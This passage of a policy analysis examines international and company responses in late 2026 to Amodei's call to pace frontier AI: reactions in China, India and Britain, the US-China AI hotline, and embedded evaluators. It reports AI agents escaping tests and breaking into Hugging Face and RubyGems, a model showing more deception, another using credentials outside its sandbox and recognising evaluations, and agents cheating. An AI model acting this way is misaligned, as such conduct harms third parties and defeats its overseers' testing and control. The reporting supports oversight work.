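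The commerce ministry was dealing with a different dispute. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The ministry replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). ABC News reports that the ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation.

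In July the ministry had made the same two points about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Both points could be true, though they sound contradictory, because companies everywhere distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, whereas the American agencies were complaining about Chinese companies distilling other companies' models. Amodei called on Washington to crack down on the practice in his essay four days after the agencies' warning, so it reached China during a trade quarrel.

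### The Cold War charge

In an editorial on 13 September, Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that would preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and keep China out of global AI governance. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) also quotes the editorial's warning that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

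The claim that Amodei wants to preserve American dominance in AI matches his public writing. He asked the American government to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted it to stop smuggling and prevent Chinese companies from renting such chips in other countries' data centres. He predicted that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

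The editorial is less convincing when it treats safety as a disguise for a plan to exclude China from governance. Amodei committed his company to outside evaluators whatever China did, and wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reported that the CEO had described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities". His full phrase was "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". The shortened quotation makes him appear to say that China leads the world in AI, when he was comparing it only with other autocracies.

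That article also quoted Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei. Liu argued that a company whose technology seems to decide the fate of nations becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, called the essay contradictory because it asks for China's help while trying to hold China back.

Speaking to the Associated Press, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised a similar objection, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Amodei's plan does not address this well. China would benefit if American companies built AI more carefully, without having to give anything in return. To persuade China to slow down too, the United States would probably have to offer something China wants, and chips are the obvious candidate.

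Amodei recognised part of the problem when he told CBS News on 13 September that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. In his second essay in November, he welcomed the hotline but still wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Some Americans shared the Chinese criticism. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it. President Trump rejected the same proposal as Global Times, but for the opposite reason. He thought that only China would gain from a slowdown.

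### Companies and researchers

The most widely shared Chinese reaction was a personal post about living with AI that surpasses people, published on 13 September by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of it. Liu wrote that AI would probably match his specialised programming within a year, but that if he stopped, other companies' models would end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he concluded.

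Samuel Marks gave much the same reason why people at American labs carry on, though he feared extinction, while Liu Shengyu was writing about his job and who would own the technology. Liu wanted the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone. He said that letting Anthropic control it would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies, the fear that had led many of the bomb's builders to work on it.

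Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent. DeepSeek did not defend the post, but as of 18 September it had not asked for it to be removed. Readers on Chinese technology forums were overwhelmingly supportive, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist". People who comment on a viral post may not be typical, but Zhang finds the anger significant because Chinese AI researchers had had the closest contact with their American colleagues. Zhang thinks many Chinese observers misjudge Amodei by looking for a hidden plan when he sincerely believes that democracies should lead in AI.

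Chinese specialists in AI policy were often more willing to cooperate. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published on 3 September, before the essay appeared, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argued for practical work on safety alongside competition. Xiao found it remarkable that the two governments had held no official AI dialogue for more than two years. But ten days later, Xiao told Global Times that Amodei, the American who was proposing talks, wanted restrictions partly to protect his company from Chinese open models.

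### China's own rules

Bensinger and Seetharaman write that China was proposing to regulate AI safety through obligations on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Some of these tools were already in use in September 2026, mainly to control what AI services show the public.

| Measure | Status in September 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures for generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Make providers answer for training data and output; require security assessments of services that could sway public opinion |
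| Labelling rules | In force since September 2025 | Require labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video |
| National security standard for generative AI | In effect since November 2025, recommended | Sets out checks on training data and answers |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since January 2026 | Commits the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance since September 2025, not binding | Describes risks, including loss of human control |
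| The safety rules Bensinger and Seetharaman describe | Proposed | Would add developer obligations, standards, assessments and outside testing |

The national standard lists 31 risks, most of which concern what a model writes, such as political content the state forbids, discrimination or false advertising. A model could pass checks for all of these and still break into another company's computers when running as an agent.

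The 2023 measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public. If a Chinese developer had run the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, the measures would not have covered its internal research model. Outside testing would close that gap only if the new rules covered internal models and unreleased agents.

China's regulators, unlike METR, have legal power over the companies they examine. But state testing would not give the public an independent check on the state, and Chinese companies have less freedom than American ones to publish findings the government dislikes. Even Liu Shengyu broke off one passage of his post because he feared it would not get past the censors.

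### Would a slowdown let China pass?

American models still led in late 2026. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first, second and third (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The best Chinese models were some months behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, ranked first on the same firm's Progress Index in early December among models that anyone can download, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

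Public rankings can understate or overstate the American lead. The leading American labs have stronger models that they have not released, so their real lead is larger than the rankings show. But by some measures Chinese models were already just as capable in September, according to ABC News, and they often cost less to use.

The gap can also close quickly in a single skill. Moonshot's previous model scored 33% on a hacking test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% before the company removed material on cyberattacks from its training, and 81% afterwards, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot therefore gave up some capability for safety without any agreement with its competitors. But it also published a model much better at hacking than its predecessor, and nobody can recall the copies.

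The size of the American lead over China limits how much time a slowdown can gain. With a six-month lead, American companies could work at half speed for a year before China drew level. That would gain them only six months, less than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

Chip controls could make up the difference. If they held Chinese developers to three quarters of their present pace while American companies worked at half of theirs, the American lead would last two years and the companies would gain one year. This connects the two parts of Amodei's position. It also partly supports Global Times's argument, because the American slowdown would depend on slowing China's progress.

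Catching up with American companies is easier for Chinese companies than overtaking them. If the American agencies are right about distillation, Chinese companies have been learning partly from American models, which helps less as they get closer. To take the lead, they would need to make more discoveries of their own. Chinese labs already make some, so this would delay them but not stop them.

A long slowdown by the West alone could let China overtake it if Chinese companies kept racing. Liu Shengyu's post suggests that some of their researchers would welcome a reason to stop, though Chinese companies also compete with one another.

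### From New York to the White House

China and the United States had talked about AI before. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a first official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of American government.

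Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations were modest. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the consultant Paul Triolo thought in July that the two sides would try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

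Hashim and colleagues wrote that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng were due to meet on 20 September, the Sunday before Xi's state visit. The New York talks were mainly about trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as candid, in-depth and constructive. Officials also discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

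Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th he told Trump that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and work together to guard against "misuse or malicious use". Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

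| | White House, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They "agree on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Hotline | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

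The texts differ less than they seem to, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Neither limits AI development. AI is seventh of the eight items in the Chinese list. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though the two militaries also agreed to reach an understanding on crisis communication.

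A hotline could still be useful, because an agent that escapes from a test can look like a foreign attack. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, Chinese officials might have traced them to American computers and suspected the American government. But OpenAI did not realise the agents were its own until 20 July, nine days after the main attack on Hugging Face. Until then, the American government could not have warned China, because nobody in the United States had recognised the incident.

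The hotline therefore depends on companies noticing incidents and reporting them to their governments. That month, Julian Gewirtz argued in Transformer that the United States will have to regulate AI at home to persuade China to cooperate.

On 10 November Bessent said the United States wanted the two sides to use the next round to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected Trump and Xi to advance it when they met in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November.

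On the eve of that summit, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the hotline or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

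## How India and other governments responded

On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, sources in India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told the Press Trust of India that the calls for a slowdown did not apply to India. "We are not at the frontier end of it," they said, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They saw no need to pause any research. They said India had never necessarily wanted to build frontier models, but wanted applications and models that worked for its own people.

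The officials were still concerned about safety. They classed an agent that goes beyond its task as a cyber incident, which organisations in India must already report, and said they were tightening the deadline for reports and the rules on what they must contain. Since 2022, organisations have had six hours to report an incident after noticing it. A stricter rule would help with break-ins that the victim detects, but not with those that only a foreign developer knows about.

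Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, said on 17 September that AI needed regulation because so much about it affects users' safety. He thought it was much easier to imagine how to keep a physical technology safe, and gave nuclear technology as an example.

Newspaper commentators wanted India to do more. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026), published on 14 September, urged India to open talks with the United States and China on a temporary pacing agreement with outside inspection, agreed capability thresholds and a fixed review date. MK criticised the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes India and China, for ending their New Delhi summit with a declaration that did nothing to restrain frontier development. This criticism is a little harsh, since the leaders had left by 14 September and so had at most two days to respond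 to Amodei.

On 18 September, the Hindustan Times opinion piece *The door is open* (2026) called on India to shape global AI safety through its own legislation. Vaishnaw moved slightly in this direction on 23 October, when he urged the countries with the three or four leading AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating AI, but he did not ask them to slow development.

### Would a slowdown help India catch up?

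India uses far more advanced AI than it builds. It is the second-largest market for both Claude and ChatGPT, according to Huxiu's *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026), a Chinese article about Indian software companies. The government supports domestic developers through the IndiaAI Mission, which has selected 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and eight for smaller models. Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026) lists Sarvam's two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and others for speech, video and healthcare.

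By July the government had approved 237 projects under the mission and allocated 9.3 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one specialised processor running for an hour. A cluster of 100,000 processors, fewer than OpenAI used to train Astra, would use up India's whole allocation in just under four days. Processors differ in speed, but not by enough to change this comparison much.

India's funding is also limited. In 2024 the cabinet approved the mission with a five-year budget of about 104 billion rupees (a little over $1 billion). Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone was about fifteen times that.

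The Indian government had decided before September not to compete on scale. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of its annual Economic Survey, argues that India lacks the capital, computing capacity and energy to pursue scale for its own sake, and recommends AI designed for particular sectors.

A slowdown abroad would help India catch up only if Indian developers then moved faster than the leaders. If Indian developers now progress at half the leaders' speed, for example, they fall behind by another six months' worth of the leaders' progress every year. If the leaders then halved their speed, the gap would stop growing but not shrink. Indian developers also learn from foreign models, so their own progress might slow as well.

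A better reason for India to want a slowdown is that it would give the country's software industry time to adjust. Indian companies often charge clients for the hours their programmers work, and coding agents reduce those hours. Huxiu reports that Tata Consultancy Services, one of the largest of these companies, has laid off about 12,200 people. It also reports that an index of Indian IT shares had fallen about 21% in 2026 by mid-September. But the industry seems to be changing rather than collapsing, since software exports grew 8.2% to $221.4 billion in the year to March 2026.

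Indian businesses could also cope with a slowdown for some time. Business Today's *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway* (2026) reports that on 24 September Srikanth Velamakanni, the head of the industry association Nasscom, said they had five to ten years of work ahead putting AI to use even if innovation stopped that day. He was not asking for a pause. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), published on 1 October, also thought that wider adoption and its consequences were India's more immediate concern.

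Nasscom was not counting on a slowdown. In November it asked the government for a scheme to help IT companies adapt to AI, initially for three years, as Hindustan Times' *Nasscom seeks AI transformation scheme for IT firms in Budget 2027-28* (2026) reports.

### Would it lock India out?

MK also warned that a pause could "freeze the existing hierarchy" and wanted India to demand wider access to AI in return for restraint. An agreement that capped how capable models may be would hold the leaders at that level, so India could eventually catch up, but one that restricted who may buy advanced processors could keep India behind for good.

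India has reason to worry about the second kind. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced processors to most countries. It exempted 18 close partners, but not India. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply. Amodei wants to restrict sales to authoritarian countries, which would not include India. But under his plan, companies in democratic countries would negotiate the safety standards and speed limits, and India would have little say because it has no frontier developer.

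Models that anyone can download offer India some protection, because their developers cannot cut off access later. MK reports that President Xi used the BRICS summit to propose cooperation on open-source AI. If India joined, it would depend less on American companies and more on Chinese ones.

Pausing Indian research would do almost nothing to protect India from incidents like those of the summer. The OpenAI agents that attacked RubyGems could as easily have attacked an Indian service. The ministry was therefore right that India had no reason to stop its own work. But because foreign agents could attack Indian services, India has a strong interest in how carefully American and Chinese companies do their work. The officials' argument about India's distance from the frontier is irrelevant to that interest.

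Pankit Desai, who runs the Indian cybersecurity company Sequretek, doubted that those companies would slow down at all. He cited competition and distrust between opposing camps, according to Das (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*

### From guidelines to a promised law

The ministry's September position was consistent with what India had said for a year. The foreword to the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), released on 5 November, criticises a few global players' control of most of the world's computing power, data and models. The guidelines set out seven principles and proposed an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute. In December the government told the upper house of parliament that existing laws and sector regulators could handle most AI regulation, so India did not need a single law covering AI at that stage.

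India took the same approach when it hosted the global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Britain had started the series at Bletchley Park in 2023 with a meeting on the dangers of frontier AI. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around "people, planet and progress", with much more emphasis on access and economic development. Sarvam presented its two models there.

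India's government changed its mind about legislation, but the shift began before the September crisis. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, reports that Vaishnaw suggested in June that India might need a new law. On 9 July, a week before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said it would start drafting one.

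Vaishnaw was more definite on 8 October, when he said that the "time has come" to regulate AI, according to Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026). He promised a consultation paper within a month, focusing on safety, deepfakes and skills. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he expected industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks.

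On 23 October he said the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, as Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reports. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he did not say what had changed the government's position or set out any draft obligations.

The consultation paper was still not out on 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The delay could improve the paper, because a law written mainly against deepfakes would have little effect on agents that break into computers.

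### Britain and the power to switch AI off

British politicians were discussing stronger measures before Amodei's essay appeared. On 8 September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) described bills in Britain and the United States that would ban superintelligent AI. Another British proposal would create a legal "kill switch" for emergencies.

| British proposal | What it would do | Position in autumn 2026 |
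|---|---|---|
| Emergency kill switch | Let Britain cut off a dangerous AI model | Government opposed; Parliament had not voted by 14 September |
| Alex Sobel's bill | Ban superintelligent AI | Backed by more than 70 MPs and peers; government opposed on 15 September |
| Comprehensive AI bill | Create a legal system of oversight | Demanded by a parliamentary committee on 14 September; government undecided in October |

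The government argued that blocking a model inside Britain would achieve little if people elsewhere could still use it or develop another, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which draws on a BBC report. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sympathised. He thought a single country could not make such a switch work without the AI providers and the operators of the wider infrastructure, Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026) reports. (The Slovenian magazine's headline says that Parliament rejected the switch, but its article says the vote had yet to take place.)

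The government was right that a British switch could not stop agents in Texas from attacking British computers. But the switch could stop agents running in British data centres, or keep British companies from giving a dangerous model access to their systems. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law can also reach one frontier developer more directly than most countries' laws can.

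Sobel's supporters wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, but the government said a ban was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The bill has little chance of passing because backbenchers' bills seldom become law against the government's wishes. A ban would also need a workable test of when a system is close to superintelligence.

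The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which considered existing law unfit to manage the risks of AI, called for a comprehensive bill. *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats* (The News International, 2026) links the call to that week's panic about extinction, but the committee had opened its inquiry in 2025. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by 8 October the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

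Britain's main practical contribution, AISI's testing of new models, depends on American companies' consent. On 25 September Business Standard reported that Trump had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from a British agency. A law could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain, but the companies might then delay sales in Britain or not sell there at all.

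### The European Union's existing powers

The European Union already had some power to remove a model from the market under its AI Act. The act places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, including risk assessments and the incident reports that became an issue in the German wiki case. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's launch. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

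Withdrawing a model would end its sales in Europe but would not switch it off in an American data centre. The threat of losing such a large market could still make a developer more careful. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission might have had no power over the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

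## Late September to December: what the companies did about pace

The promise to let outside evaluators in is the easiest of September's promises to check, and Anthropic began to act on it within a week. On 18 September it announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, would lead a team of evaluators working inside Anthropic. The evaluators were to test models, their alignment and their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

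On 15 October Anthropic said it had also started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names a third evaluator, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

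### What METR could publish

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team could publish its conclusions without a company veto. However, Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions of the evidence behind them.

METR's assessment of 5 November found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR staff had been working on the assessment at Anthropic since 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the text. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included estimates of progress in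 algorithms and details of forecasts.

Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who also keep much of what they see confidential. But bank supervisors can pass what they find to a regulator with the power to act on it, and METR has no such regulator to report to. Evidence that Anthropic redacts may therefore never reach anyone who could overrule the company.

METR was also going to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. This is a serious omission for anyone judging the pacing plan, because Amodei's case for slowing down depends on companies using the extra time for alignment. The division of computing power is one of the few figures that could show whether they do.

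### How independent the evaluators are

Four days after Amodei's first essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it was not. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to step aside, and that METR was too small for the job anyway.

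Both sides can cite METR's November disclosures. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Karpf had predicted in September that evaluators would apply for jobs at the companies they examined, and a case close to that appeared about two months later. But METR took no money from Anthropic, only free use of its models, and it publicly criticised both the redactions and Anthropic's August risk report. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future because of such criticism, a pressure that a supervisor with legal powers would not face.

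Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine and not to depend on it financially, yet Anthropic is paying Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. The payments are unlikely to make Accenture dependent. Even if the whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would amount to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture's other business with Anthropic, helping clients adopt Claude, is a greater concern.

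Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, EconoTimes reports. No standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, as Anthropic acknowledged when it hired Accenture.

### Whether the other companies followed

Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would "do the same" as Anthropic. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI was expanding its work with outside evaluators by the end of the month. This was less than a permanent team with access similar to an employee's. The article also reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

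METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI trying to defeat the system that monitors its internal agents, and they found weaknesses. But they studied the system as it was up to 21 July, so their findings are poor evidence that OpenAI kept a promise it made in September. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use. METR had not verified the fixes, which a permanent team could do.

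Google had worked with an outside assessor before September, in a February and March 2026 pilot in which METR studied whether agents inside AI companies could start operating outside their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants. Neither Microsoft nor xAI appears in the report or among the past partners on METR's website, though either could have used another evaluator.

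| Company | Took part in METR's pilot | Signed the White House Accord | Embedded evaluators by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | METR team in place, Accenture and SecureBio engaged |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Promised, no permanent team reported |
| Google | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Microsoft | No | No | None reported |
| xAI | No | Yes | None reported |

The Accord calls for an independent auditor or evaluator but does not require one to be embedded in the company, so Google and xAI could meet its terms without copying Anthropic. Microsoft's lack of any reported arrangement is more awkward than xAI's because Nadella had explicitly supported embedded evaluators in September.

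### New models kept coming

OpenAI made the clearest sacrifice when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it did so because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported the decision on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, which said the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

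GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, about two to seven weeks after the worse-behaved model that OpenAI held back had been due. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new model scored about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. Holding back the earlier model in favor of a better-behaved one was a real safeguard, but it delayed customers only briefly.

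OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, does not say how long the pause lasted. The pause affected development itself, which shelving a finished model may not do. However, OpenAI was responding to a particular accident, as it had in August, and had not agreed to a slower pace.

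Google, by contrast, showed no public sign of slowing. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. Three weeks earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on Artificial Analysis's index, nine points above Gemini 4 Argon, though only selected users could try it. Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slowdown, released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and by 17 November Fable 5.2 ranked first.

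These release dates are better evidence about marketing than about research. Google's four models in seven weeks, a rate of about 30 a year, don't show that it can train 30 new generations a year, because a company can finish several models in the summer, or make several versions of one, and release them a few weeks apart. A company that stops releasing models may also still be training stronger ones and using them for its own research. The model behind most of the July attack, for example, was unreleased.

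The release date of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI is sometimes willing to make customers wait. To tell whether development slowed, though, outsiders would need to know what the companies were training and how quickly those models improved. OpenAI published some of that information in November.

### Whether the new models behaved better

Slowing down is meant to give companies time to make models safer, so the behaviour of the autumn's models matters as much as their number. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting* (2026). Most of that improvement came before the 5.2 models, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%.

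The twelvefold fall concerns the kind of behaviour that caused the summer's break-ins. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

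Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and it suspects a test in 960 of those runs. Only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in those conditions could still be about 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The model might behave equally well whether or not it suspects a test, but the testers could not establish that from these runs. Ten times as many runs would help, provided the extra ones were no easier to recognise as tests.

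In early December the security company Gray Swan published its own results for how often agents cheat, across 25 scenarios, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

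With only 25 scenarios, a single weakness can change a model's score considerably. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as Fable 5.2. The differences among the top three models may reflect the choice of tasks, but Grok 4.7 is much too far behind them for that alone to explain the gap. Musk had written "Dario is right" in September, but on this measure xAI had more to fix than the other developers that endorsed Amodei's plan, except Google with its older Flash model.

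### Amodei's second essay

In November Amodei set out what the law should require. He based the outline on five principles.

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to submit to testing and auditing.
3. They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Companies would pace the frontier of AI more generally.

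The first three principles would give outsiders better information. The last two would restrict development, which goes further than anything in the White House Accord. Separating those two makes sense, because a company could release models slowly while letting AI take over more and more of its internal research, which the speed limit on self-improvement is meant to address.

Amodei called these principles a minimum. He wrote that any federal law should mostly leave states free to set stricter rules, and that complying with it should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. That position makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of seeking a weak national law that would block stronger state ones. Amodei also differs from Sacks, who preferred liability to regulation, in wanting both.

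But Amodei rejected a halt, writing that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian countries might develop more advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He described Anthropic's actions so far as first steps towards following the framework voluntarily, which it hoped to make more formal over time.

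He defends Anthropic's conduct by pointing to what he calls the Race to the Top. If the company is known for a responsible practice, he argues, talented people choose to work there, and competitors copy the practice to win them back. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice attracted them. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

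*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 2 December, attacked that trade. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, and was drawing others into both races. He thought this might be worthwhile if Anthropic's standards were high enough to make superintelligence safe, but he considered them "woefully inadequate". He also objected that Amodei asserted, with little argument, that good choices could make the risks very small. Because Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top also works from second place, Mowshowitz saw less reason for Anthropic to insist on being first.

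The evaluator pledge is a small test of Amodei's theory. On the day it appeared, Altman promised to copy it, as the theory predicts. But nearly three months later, Anthropic was the only one of the five companies reported to have a permanent METR team inside it. Competitors seem to have copied the announcement much faster than the practice, so the theory is a weak reason to rely on voluntary action. Amodei's turn towards legislation suggests he partly agrees.

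Mowshowitz strongly agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability, and thought America's lead over China was large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He mainly disputed the essay's idea that careful management and a moderate slowdown would be enough for systems far more capable than today's.

### What perplexity measures

A law or agreement to limit capabilities needs a way to measure them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that by 23 November Pachocki had proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as a shared measure.

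To calculate perplexity, researchers show a model some text and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. Suppose the text has three words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

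Developers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss. They measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. A lower figure means better prediction.

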